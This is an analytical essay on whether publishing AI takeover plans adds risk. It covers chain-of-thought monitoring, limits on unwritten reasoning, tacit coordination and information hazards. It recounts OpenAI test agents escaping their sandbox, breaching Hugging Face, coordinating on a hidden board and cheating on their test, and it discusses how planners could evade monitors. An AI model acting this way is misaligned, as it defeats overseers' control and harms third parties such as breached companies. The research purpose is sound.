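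These tests provide little evidence about *d*, because the models had the main idea in context from the start. They do show that models could already act on an idea someone else supplied.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and pursued targets that nobody had given them. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions on a computer to complete a task.) According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. One test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI cut the agents off from the internet and did not allow them to communicate with one another.

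The agents got around both restrictions. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and they also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their tasks. DW reports that OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI says that the agents were trying to complete their tests, so this was cheating rather than an attempted takeover.

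Even so, some of what they did without any human telling them to looks like strategy. They set up a hidden message board and divided the work, with some looking for flaws and others for login details. Agents offered their expertise in exchange for help. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information that might be useful to the group.

The agents didn't start with a grand plan, however. On 12 May, during an earlier training run, an agent left a note asking whether anyone had found a missing file, though its reasoning shows that it did not expect this to work. According to OpenAI, agents often left such notes as reminders to themselves, and other agents that found them realised that they could communicate. The company thinks the habit came from training in which it had let agents work together. Training also rewarded some elaborate forms of cheating. A system can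 therefore arrive at a strategy by stumbling on part of it and finding that it works, without having read about it or worked it out in advance.

The message board shows the idea effect among the agents. Those that had found a way onto the internet posted their methods, and others used them instead of having to discover the first step themselves. Similarly, Axios reports that in a separate test, a model found a digital key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access.

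But losing the text did not hold the agents back for long. According to OpenAI's timeline, the company rebuilt the system that contained the message board on 8 July, which erased the agents' notes. By the end of that day, the agents had regained access to the internet and started another board. This is only a rough test of withholding, because earlier training may have left the agents inclined to try the same things, and they could see at once whether an attempt had worked. It still suggests that for technical methods with quick feedback, *d* can be close to 1 when many agents keep trying.

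The agents' judgement was much worse than their technical skill. After reaching the internet, some agents read the research paper and code behind ExploitGym and concluded that the marking would check how they had found an answer as well as whether it was correct. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answers. OpenAI's own version of the test did not check this, so the extra attacks gained them nothing. The published material made their strategy worse because it was accurate about the public test but not about the one they were taking.

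The agents were also slow to give up. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Such persistence can produce discoveries without much strategic insight. The agents were poorly organised, getting in each other's way and accepting orders from strangers, though some refused to take part.

The agents exploited several previously unknown flaws, so no text could have described exactly what to do, but their general approach may have come from their training data. Public writing on computer security describes how attackers steal credentials and move from one machine to the next, and stories such as Branwen's describe AI models breaking out of their training environments. Training data taken from the web probably includes a great deal of both. Researchers would have to run a similar test on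 a model trained without such material to find out whether the agents would have arrived at the general approach anyway. Future models will be even harder to test this way, since accounts of this incident are now public too.

The agents also had the advantage that nobody was reading their reasoning as they worked, which a system planning a takeover might not have. OpenAI had software to monitor models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

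## Planning while being watched

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could leave notes for one another and try again whenever an attempt failed, and nobody was reading their reasoning as they worked. A system planning a takeover might have none of these advantages. It could then fail to invent a plan that it is capable of inventing, which would make *d*, its chance of discovering one unaided, much lower than its ability suggests.

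Anthropic also distinguishes what a model can do in principle from what it can do in practice. In an April 2026 update on the risks from its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company judges that the model may be capable of every task in its risk scenarios, such as secretly copying a model off the company's servers. This judgment assumes plenty of computing power, no monitoring and the chance to "fail and iterate", so the company looks mainly at whether the model could do these things covertly and without practice.

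### What a planner at work lacks

Suppose that each time a system tries to think of a takeover plan, it has a probability *p* of finding a good one, and that people reading its reasoning have a probability *q* of noticing and stopping it. The chance that it ever finds a plan without being stopped is:

*p*(1 − *q*) / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

With a *p* of 1%, a system that nobody watches would almost certainly find a plan within 500 tries. If readers have a 5% chance of noticing each try, the system's chance of success falls to about 16%. If readers have a 0.1% chance of noticing, the system's chance of success is about 91%. The numbers are invented, but they show that even fairly careless reading can make a large difference when good ideas are rare. A system that expects people to notice might not try at all.

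A model also typically starts a new task with only what it learned in training and what people give it. If a plan takes 20 hours of thought and each task leaves room for one hour, the model can't simply spread the work over 20 tasks. It would have to save notes on its progress somewhere, and people could read them.

Having many copies also helps less if they can't communicate. One copy in a thousand may come up with a plan but be unable to share it with the other 999. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists constraints on the spread of complex plans as one of the company's safeguards.

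A failed takeover attempt would probably lead people to shut the system down or watch it much more closely. A system that gets only one attempt can't learn from repeated failures as a hacker can, so it has to do more of its planning in advance.

### Why hard planning needs written reasoning

Most current models reason in text before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. Part of this is habit, but part of it is necessary. Nearly all of these models use a design called the transformer, which produces each word fragment by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. The top layer's results can return to the bottom layer only as a written fragment, which the model then reads like any other text. If a chain of reasoning has more steps than one trip through the stack allows, the model has to write some of it down. Similarly, most people can do long division on paper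 but not in their heads.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues describe written reasoning as a transformer's working memory. They expect people to be able to understand most of it, because models learn to write from human text. They think harms that require planning ahead and avoiding detection probably need this kind of reasoning, but they leave open whether the most serious harms do.

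Three researchers at Google DeepMind worked out how long a chain of unwritten computation can be. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated an upper limit for Google's Gemma 3 27B model:

11,322 + 20 × log₂(*T*) operations

*T* is the number of text fragments the model is processing, and an operation is a step as simple as adding two numbers. At the model's maximum text length, the limit is 11,662 operations. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20, so giving a model more to read barely extends the chain. Writing does extend it, because each new fragment starts another pass through the layers.

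Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point to a theoretical result about planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. If some widely believed conjectures hold, no short chain of operations can solve this problem in general, even with vast parallel computation. The result is about a general method for ever larger problems, so it doesn't show whether a particular takeover plan needs long reasoning. The limit also depends on the model's design, and would disappear if developers gave a model a lasting memory that people couldn't read.

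### How much models can do without writing

Researchers measure unwritten reasoning by finding a model's time horizon when it has to answer immediately. Subramani writes in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without* that, until recently, the best models reached two or three minutes, and that this figure doubled about once a year.

That trend broke in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests on competition mathematics by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute put Astra's unwritten time horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the old rate, that increase would have taken about three years. The institute warned that the figure might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

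A broader set of 37 tests gave a similar but much less certain answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so those ten were too easy to show its limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary tests with problems lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all. They concluded that its time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5. A commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail such tests, and said only that the figure is probably above eight minutes.

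The average combines very different results across tasks. Astra's time horizon was only about a minute on chess puzzles and less than that on KenKen, a number puzzle. Both require trying a move, following its consequences and going back, which is closer to planning than recalling a fact is. But Astra scored 85% on 97 open-ended questions about strategic scheming, compared with 36% for GPT-5.5.

Subramani tested chains of linked facts. To answer one question, a model had to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra always answered correctly, and Sol did so 30% of the time. When the question replaced "Belgrade" with a description of the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra's score fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. With two more links, which identified the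 river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra managed only 20%. (Subramani left the answers out of the forum version of the post so that models would not train on them.)

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are obscure, up from two or three for Sol. A person who knew the facts could answer these questions in under two minutes, so being able to do 30 minutes of competition mathematics doesn't mean being able to do 30 minutes of every kind of thinking. Subramani guesses that a takeover would require many more steps, but admits not knowing how one would be done.

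It isn't clear why Astra improved so much. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, says that better pretraining has made models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". Others suspect Astra's design, which sends information through some layers more than once. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), this means part of its reasoning is not in words. OpenAI replied that it had limited the technique, and Pachocki has said that the depth of computation in its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Subramani suspects that even this much looping helps a lot, because the model gets several chances to look up a fact.

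*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, measured this depth in models whose weights anyone can download. It found that the depth has grown slowly in recent years, but that designs which reason in internal states instead of text could increase it enormously. Models could therefore have much less need to write plans down within a single generation.

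### What a published plan could replace

A system that learned a plan in training could skip most of the search that would otherwise need written reasoning. It would have to propose ideas, follow each one's consequences and discard the failures if it were inventing the plan itself. Recalling a plan would mainly require noticing that its situation resembles the one described in the text. That may take only a few reasoning steps, and Astra can already do a few without writing them down.

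A plan learned in training would also make up for the lack of private memory. Every copy of the model would have the plan at the start of every task, so copies would not need to save notes or pass the plan to each other.

The copies would still have to settle on the same plan without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. Any place would do as long as both chose it. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, meaning one that stands out and that each person expects the other to expect.

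A well-known takeover plan could work the same way. Suppose five copies of a system each know the same 20 equally good plans and choose one at random. The chance that they all choose the same one is 1 in 20⁴, or 1 in 160,000. If one of the plans is famous, the copies might all choose it for that reason alone.

Language models are fairly good at finding focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to choose what others would choose, the models did about as well as the Amsterdam group but clearly worse than the Nottingham group, often because they missed cultural cues. Models from the same family agreed with one another more. Longer reasoning didn't help and sometimes made results worse.

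These results suggest that copies of one model might settle on the same plan even without a published one, since they tend to find the same things obvious. But the models in these experiments chose from a short list of options, which copies thinking up their own plans would not have. A published plan might matter more to systems from different companies, which have less in common.

The concern about focal points is a weak reason to withhold a new plan, because a focal point has to be prominent and an obscure forum post isn't. The texts most likely to serve as focal points are famous ones, such as *AI 2027*, which have been public for some time. People can read them too, so they would have some idea of what to expect from AI systems that followed them.

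### Thinking that readers might miss

Even models with ordinary designs do some reasoning that leaves no trace in their text. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on multiplication, arithmetic and counting variables in code. Inserting meaningless filler, such as a fixed list of animals, before the models had to answer raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, although they still did worse than when they wrote out their reasoning.

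Filler lets a model do more calculations in parallel, but does little to increase how many it can do in sequence. Anthropic found a similar benefit in Mythos Preview and concluded that the extra reasoning must be almost entirely parallel. That might help a system compare several plans it already knows, but would be much less useful for working out a long one. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could not hide its work on mathematics problems hard enough to need written reasoning. The evidence therefore still supports a limit on long unwritten reasoning, though that limit has risen quickly.

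A more serious objection is that a system might do much of its planning in plain view. Companies want AI to look for weaknesses in their defences, anticipate what rivals will do and organise large projects. Readers would see nothing strange in a model thinking hard about strategy as part of such work. Its conclusions might be just as useful for a takeover, and it might reach them without looking for them. Watching may therefore lower *d* very little for ideas close to ordinary work, though it should lower it more for an idea that no normal assignment would lead to.

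### Fitting a plan to the situation

A published plan describes imagined circumstances, so a real system would have to adapt it to its own access, the people it deals with and whatever has changed since the author wrote it. The Hugging Face agents, for example, went wrong by relying on an accurate description of a slightly different test. Adapting a plan also takes reasoning, and if the reasoning is long enough, the system has to write it down.

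Suppose that inventing a plan takes ten hours of written reasoning, adapting a published one takes two, and people reading that reasoning have a 5% chance of noticing the planning in each hour. The system would have about a 60% chance of inventing a plan unnoticed and about a 90% chance of adapting one unnoticed. The published plan would therefore help even though the system would still have to reason in writing.

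A published plan would help more if adapting it took only ten minutes and the system could do 30 minutes' worth of such thinking without writing it down, because people reading what the system writes would then see no sign of the adaptation. A system limited to three minutes, about the figure for GPT-5.5, would still have to write some of the adaptation down. A system that could manage ten hours could invent the plan without writing anything, so it would no longer need a published one.

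## What a published plan adds to what a planner could work out alone

Systems of intermediate ability gain the most from a published takeover plan. Weak systems would fail even with a good plan, and very strong ones would probably have thought of the published plan already.

### Risk at three levels of ability

The added risk from publication is easiest to calculate for a system that has no chance of success without the idea. Let *x* be the chance that the system can carry out a plan it has. As before, *d* is the chance of unaided discovery, and *r* is the chance that the text supplies the idea to a system that has missed it. Then:

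added risk = *x* × *r* × (1 − *d*)

The table compares three systems, with *r* set at one half for each.

| System | *x* | *d* | Chance of success if the plan stays private | Added by publication | Chance of success if the plan is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0048 | 0.0053 |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Very strong | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.9405 | 0.0048 | 0.9453 |

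Publication adds about 0.005 to the risk from both the weak system and the very strong one. It adds 0.09 to the risk from the middling one, about 19 times as much. The weak system's chance of success rises tenfold, but it was almost zero before publication.

These numbers are only illustrative, and they assume a system that would try to take over. If only one middling system in a hundred would try, the average addition across all of them is 0.0009. If a system that tries would otherwise use another plan with a 0.2 chance of working, the published plan adds only 0.03, because it raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.3 instead of from zero. The value of *r* could also be far from one half, depending on how the model is trained and whether it can search the web.

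A middling system gains from publication even if invention doesn't lag behind execution. If *x* and *d* were always equal, publication would add at most 0.125, when both were 0.5. With a lag it can add more, such as 0.225 when *x* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1. A short window would therefore reduce the added risk without removing it.

The formula treats execution and invention as independent, so it probably overstates what a published plan adds. If three middling systems in ten can carry out a plan, those three are likely to be more inventive than the other seven. If *d* were 0.7 for those three, the addition would be halved to 0.045.

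### Whether many copies would find the plan anyway

Probably the best argument that withholding a plan is pointless is that companies run many copies of a model, and any copy might find the plan on its own. If each independent attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance of finding the plan at least once rises from 63% after 1,000 attempts to more than 99% after 5,000. If *d* is 0.99, publication adds only 0.0015 to the risk from the middling system. A popular model answers far more than 5,000 requests a day, though few of them involve planning a takeover.

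But an average chance of 1 in 1,000 per attempt can hide blind spots that copies of one model share. A model might never think of nine plans out of ten, but have a 1-in-100 chance per attempt of thinking of each of the others. Its average chance would still be 1 in 1,000, yet 1,000 attempts would find a randomly chosen plan only about 10% of the time, and a million attempts would do no better.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that whenever a model's chance of success varies from problem to problem, repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula for independent attempts predicts. They also found that attempts at any one problem are close to independent. Extra copies of a model therefore help in finding an idea unless the model has no chance of reaching it. A researcher with an unpublished plan would have to test models to learn whether they have any chance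 of reaching its ideas.

Correlation makes such testing harder too. Bay and Yearick borrow a formula from survey research, where several people from one household tell a pollster less than the same number of strangers. If the correlation between attempts is ρ, then *n* attempts are worth as much for estimating a model's overall success rate as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the results of attempts at the same plan have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand attempts give about as much information as ten independent ones. Researchers who wanted to estimate *d* for takeover plans in general would learn more by trying many different unpublished plans a few times each than by trying one plan a thousand times.

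Models from different companies also tend to miss the same things. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, withheld the decisions themselves, and asked the agents what to do next. They marked the answers against 406 criteria. The two best agents met about 41% of the criteria and the worst met 18%. All five agents failed 182 of the criteria. If their failures had been unrelated, they would all have failed only about 60. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the agents might have met some of those criteria if they had been given a thousand attempts. The three researchers also work for Gamow Labs, which offers to produce tasks like these for other companies, so they have an interest in showing that models need such tasks.

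Questions with no right answer show how narrow a model's usual ideas are. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and disputed this description. The river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 answers, but the models also gave many rarer comparisons, including 23 that each appeared in fewer than seven answers.

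Schaeffer and colleagues also think the original measure exaggerated how alike the models were. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still counted as similar because they answered the same question. A real effect remained, since pairs in the original data counted as similar two to three times as often. Nobody collected human answers for comparison, so people's answers might be just as similar.

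If takeover plans are like metaphors, most copies of a model would propose the same obvious plan, but a large number of copies would also produce some unusual ones. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably widened the range of answers. Of the 37 different comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once. One copy that writes a long list of options might therefore come up with more unusual plans than many copies that each look for the best one. This favours the "would devise it anyway" argument, at least for a system that is free to spend time on such lists.

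### Recognising and keeping a good idea

A system that generates thousands of plans benefits from a good one only if it can pick it out. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), researchers had a small model attempt mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. It produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems within 100 attempts, and to 98.4% within 10,000. The researchers then chose a single answer to each problem, either by majority vote or with another model that scored the answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, even the method that improved most went only from 40.5% of problems correct to 41.4%.

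Voting fails because it favours common answers. Bay and Yearick calculate that a vote settles within a few dozen attempts, after which extra attempts only make the model more confident in its usual answer, whether or not it is right. Copies of a model voting on takeover plans would choose whichever plan most of them had thought of over an unusual one, just as they would choose the river if they voted on metaphors for time.

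To choose among ideas better than a vote does, a judge would need information about which ones work. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that drawing more samples doesn't provide this information. It makes a useful idea more likely to appear, but no easier to recognise. The paper also warns that a method for checking finished work may not help in choosing among the intermediate steps. This is a serious problem for takeover plans, because the only complete check is an actual attempt.

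A copy that recognises a good plan still has to keep it and pass it on, which is difficult if people are watching and the copies can't communicate. Suppose there is a 99% chance that at least one copy thinks of the plan, a 30% chance that this copy sees how good it is, and a 50% chance that it gets the plan to copies that could use it. The chance that the system benefits from its own discovery is then only about 15%. With that as *d*, publication adds about 0.13 to the risk from the middling system, more than in the original example. (The system would have to recognise the merit of a published plan too, but *r* already allows for that.)

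### What a planner can work out by thinking

Some parts of a takeover plan are much easier to work out than others. The table divides a plan's content into five kinds, with examples from Clymer's story about the model U3.

| Content | Example from the story | Can a planner get it by thought alone? |
|---|---|---|
| General aims | Gain power and avoid being switched off | Almost always |
| Options | Start a war with fabricated intelligence | Yes, if it thinks of looking there |
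| Order of steps | Weaken safety measures before starting the war | Partly, because it can't test the sequence |
| Facts about defenders | What the developer would notice | No |
| Practical skill | Producing the pathogens | No |

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds for general aims, so text that describes only those adds almost nothing.

A planner can have all the facts it needs and still miss an option. Wars and forged evidence are both familiar from history, so a model that had never read Clymer's story could still connect them. But it would have to pick out that connection from many others. With just 100 familiar methods, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three.

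Putting the steps of a plan in order takes judgement as well as search. The agents that Reilly and colleagues tested met 47% of the criteria that involved identifying something, but only 21% of those that involved choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. In one drug-discovery task, four of the five agents designed the experiment that the laboratory had put first, but ranked it second. A system like this might already know every step in a published plan and still learn from their order.

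Facts about defenders are harder to work out by reasoning alone, because they depend on what particular people have decided. A planner can infer that a company probably monitors its models, but not that its software checks only one conversation in ten.

In his 2023 essay *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that the knowledge a misaligned model would need to deceive its overseers is almost certainly "not derivable from scratch", though a model could assemble much of it from the internet. The model would need to know that its goals differ from its overseers' and that they would probably switch it off if they found out. It would also need to tell tests from real use, know what good behaviour looks like to its overseers, and understand how they might examine its internal workings. Millidge thinks it would need almost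 perfect knowledge of all this, because it wouldn't get another chance if it were caught.

Millidge's argument is stronger for some items on his list than for others. A model with a general understanding of people could work out that they would switch off a dangerous machine, but not which inspection methods a particular company uses. Millidge accepts that a superintelligent AI might infer enough of what was missing, but says nobody knows this for sure. A near-human-level system would be less likely to do so.

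A system can also learn about its defenders by looking around. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found security flaws that nobody had published. But a system that looks around risks being discovered, so a published description of the defences is most useful to one that people are watching closely. Such descriptions also go out of date or, as those agents found, don't fit the particular situation.

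A plan needs all of its parts, so *d* can't be higher than the chance of getting the hardest part. A system might have a 0.5 chance of thinking of the right option, a 0.8 chance of putting the steps in the right order and a 0.5 chance of learning the necessary facts about its defenders. If these chances are independent, *d* is 0.2. A text that supplied only the facts would double the chance that the system had a complete plan, even if the text never mentioned a takeover.

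### Drawing attention to what is already public

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information. He distinguishes several kinds, including data hazards, which come from specific details such as a blueprint. A general idea can create an idea hazard even without the details, because a skilled reader may be able to work them out. Bostrom notes that even showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it.

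An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea, even one that is already public. An adversary has countless ways to do harm to consider, and anyone who points out the most promising ones shortens the search. Defenders can easily do this by accident. Bostrom warns that the better they focus on their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an enemy.

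A published takeover plan could raise the risk even if every method in it was already public. A system may have read about all of those methods without singling out the combination that matters, and the plan could draw its attention to that combination. This is an attention hazard, and it weakens the defence, which writers often give, that a plan contains only public information.

Reilly and colleagues found that a model trained on most of the internet can still need such pointers. They took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added to each task one sentence that pointed to evidence in the records without giving the answer. GPT-6 Astra then got all five decisions right. In the drug-discovery task, the added sentence was an instruction to put first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from something merely associated with the effect, and the model's score rose from 4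 to 15 out of 20.

This test was very small: Astra attempted each of the five tasks only once with the extra sentence, and a second attempt without it might sometimes have succeeded by luck. Still, succeeding on all five is striking because no agent had got these decisions right before. It suggests that Astra had the relevant knowledge and wasn't using it.

Attempts at secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A researcher who announces online that they have a takeover plan too dangerous to share, and then hints at its subject, narrows the search for anyone who wants to find it.

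### A weapon that al-Qaeda had overlooked

Human planners can miss well-known options too. In April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote to the head of its military committee that, despite the extreme danger of biological weapons, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy had done this by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*.

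Al-Zawahiri noted in the same message that his enemies had started thinking about such weapons before the First World War, and he was learning about them from a published book. His organisation was also highly motivated, since Osama bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. If al-Zawahiri's account is right, a group looking for ways to kill large numbers of people had overlooked one that anyone could read about in a library.

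He may have been wrong. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest instead to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to show how small an amount of anthrax could devastate Washington. On both accounts, al-Qaeda got the idea from somebody else. Officials could have said less on television, but they couldn't have kept the Tokyo attack out of the news.

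The warnings didn't help al-Qaeda much. Al-Zawahiri thought finding a specialist would be the fastest and cheapest way to proceed, but the first scientist he used couldn't obtain what he needed and complained about a lack of money. The next person in charge had only a bachelor's degree, and the group abandoned its laboratory when the United States and its allies invaded Afghanistan in 2001. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and better equipment, but its attempt at a biological weapon also failed. In the formula's terms, both groups had the idea, but their *x* was close to zero.

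### A bomb designed from public sources

The people in the Nth Country Experiment had the opposite strengths. In 1964, the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California asked young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources, to find out whether a country with limited resources could do the same. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the experiment, reports that three recent PhDs worked on it part-time. The laboratory had allowed one year, but they took about three. After their final briefing, an experienced weapons designer told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

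The physicists worked out a great deal for themselves, but the laboratory told them what to design. They also knew that such a weapon was possible, and named this as an advantage over the scientists of the Second World War, who had been unsure. The experiment therefore suggests that *d* can be high for the details of a plan once capable people have the main idea. It provides no evidence about whether they would have thought of the main idea themselves.

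The committee that oversaw the project communicated with the physicists only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away by looking surprised. A planner can learn from an expert's reaction which of many possible routes is worth following. If a system lacks judgement rather than ideas, the replies to a takeover plan on a forum could therefore help it more than the plan itself.

Few people could have repeated the experiment. Officials asked James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, whether any three physicists would have succeeded, and he suggested not. The three in the experiment were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Frank also rejected the popular belief that a few pieces of paper could pass the secret of the bomb to another country, because understanding is much harder to transfer than facts. Building a weapon also takes much more than a design.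 The National Security Archive considers access to nuclear material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

A public description of the main idea, even without the details, would have given planners as able as these physicists most of what they needed. A writer who publishes the main idea of a takeover plan but leaves out the technical steps may therefore be withholding the part that a capable AI system could most easily fill in.

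### When information is not the obstacle

Al-Qaeda's failure suggests that planners may often fail for reasons other than a lack of information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants then worked independently for eight weeks on tasks that resembled parts of the process of making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

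The AI seemed to help people get further before they failed. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

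Participants in both groups said that YouTube had helped them most. This fits the view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practising and can't easily put into words. A written takeover plan could supply little of it.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, think that tacit knowledge is only part of the explanation. They reviewed participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials. Many had also asked for wrong materials, and only 29 used the right ones with the right method in their final attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. The AI models had often given incorrect advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

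Much of the information people had in the trial was wrong, so information was an obstacle after all. This weakens the trial as evidence that a good published plan would make no difference. Still, a novice who can't tell good advice from bad gains little from more of it, and the same is true of an AI system reading takeover plans.

AI help made a bigger difference when the work was entirely digital. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets, and beat experts on three of the four that had expert results. But AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

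An AI system that wants to take over has different strengths from a novice in a laboratory. Its *x* could be fairly high for a plan carried out entirely on computers, and a missing idea could then be its main obstacle. For a plan that depends on laboratory work, its *x* would be low whatever it had read, unless it could get skilled people to do the work. Al-Zawahiri also needed specialists, and in more than two years he never found the right ones.

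## How published text reaches a model and what filtering removes

A model can recall a published takeover plan from training only if a developer collected the text and kept it in the training data, and the model learned it well enough. Otherwise, the model has to find the plan while it works.

### From a forum post to a training run

Anyone can read Clymer's story about the model U3 on LessWrong without an account, so crawlers can reach it too. According to the LessWrong post *Is there a safe version of the common crawl*, developers train the larger language models partly on Common Crawl, a public archive of about 400 terabytes of web pages.

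A website can ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages by listing them in a file called robots.txt. LessWrong's file mostly doesn't do this. In a thread among the notes of Cam Tice, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Geodesic Research, a user complained that the site was blocking Claude. Someone who helps run the site replied that this was a temporary fix after a bot had overloaded it, and that its robots.txt doesn't block crawlers. Another user pointed out that the file does block links to individual comments. A model given such a link can't read the comment and sometimes guesses which one the person meant.

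Developers usually remove exact copies of a text before training. This would catch a second posting of Clymer's story, but not a transcript of the podcast version, a plot summary or a critic's reply that describes the plan in order to dispute it. The discussion of a plan can easily be longer than the plan itself.

Accounts of real incidents spread in the same way. Kyle O'Brien, who works with Tice at Geodesic, expects future models to learn from the detailed accounts of the attack on Hugging Face unless developers filter them out. O'Brien (2026) is unsure how much this would help a misaligned model. One person replied that they'd had the same worry while writing an earlier comment. They thought any smart model would see their point after five minutes' thought, but didn't want to give it ideas in case it wouldn't.

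A new text takes months to reach a released model through pretraining. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, a post on a personal blog, estimates the delay by quizzing models on what happened on particular days, with eight possible answers per question. A model's errors increase around the date when its training text ends. The post estimates that Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards all came from one pretraining run, with text up to late December 2025. If so, none of them was pretrained on anything published in January 2026. The post warns that some of this speculation could be entirely wrong.

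The delay matters if the window lasts only months. If the window lasts 11 months, and a plan published on its first day takes eight months to reach a released model through pretraining, models would have the plan from pretraining for only the last three months. A plan from 2025, such as Clymer's, has already had time to reach released models this way.

### Whether one more text makes a difference

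The AI Futures Project responds to worries that its scenarios will influence AI by calling anything it writes "a drop in the ocean". AI models learn from almost everything that people have ever written, including thousands of stories about good AIs, thousands about bad ones and millions about good and bad people. The project therefore expects the harm from one more story to be much smaller than the benefit of getting people to think about the future of AI.

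A single published scenario is a tiny share of a model's training data. A scenario of 6,000 words is about 8,000 text fragments. In a training set of 500 billion fragments, which is small by the standards of leading companies, it makes up about one part in 60 million.

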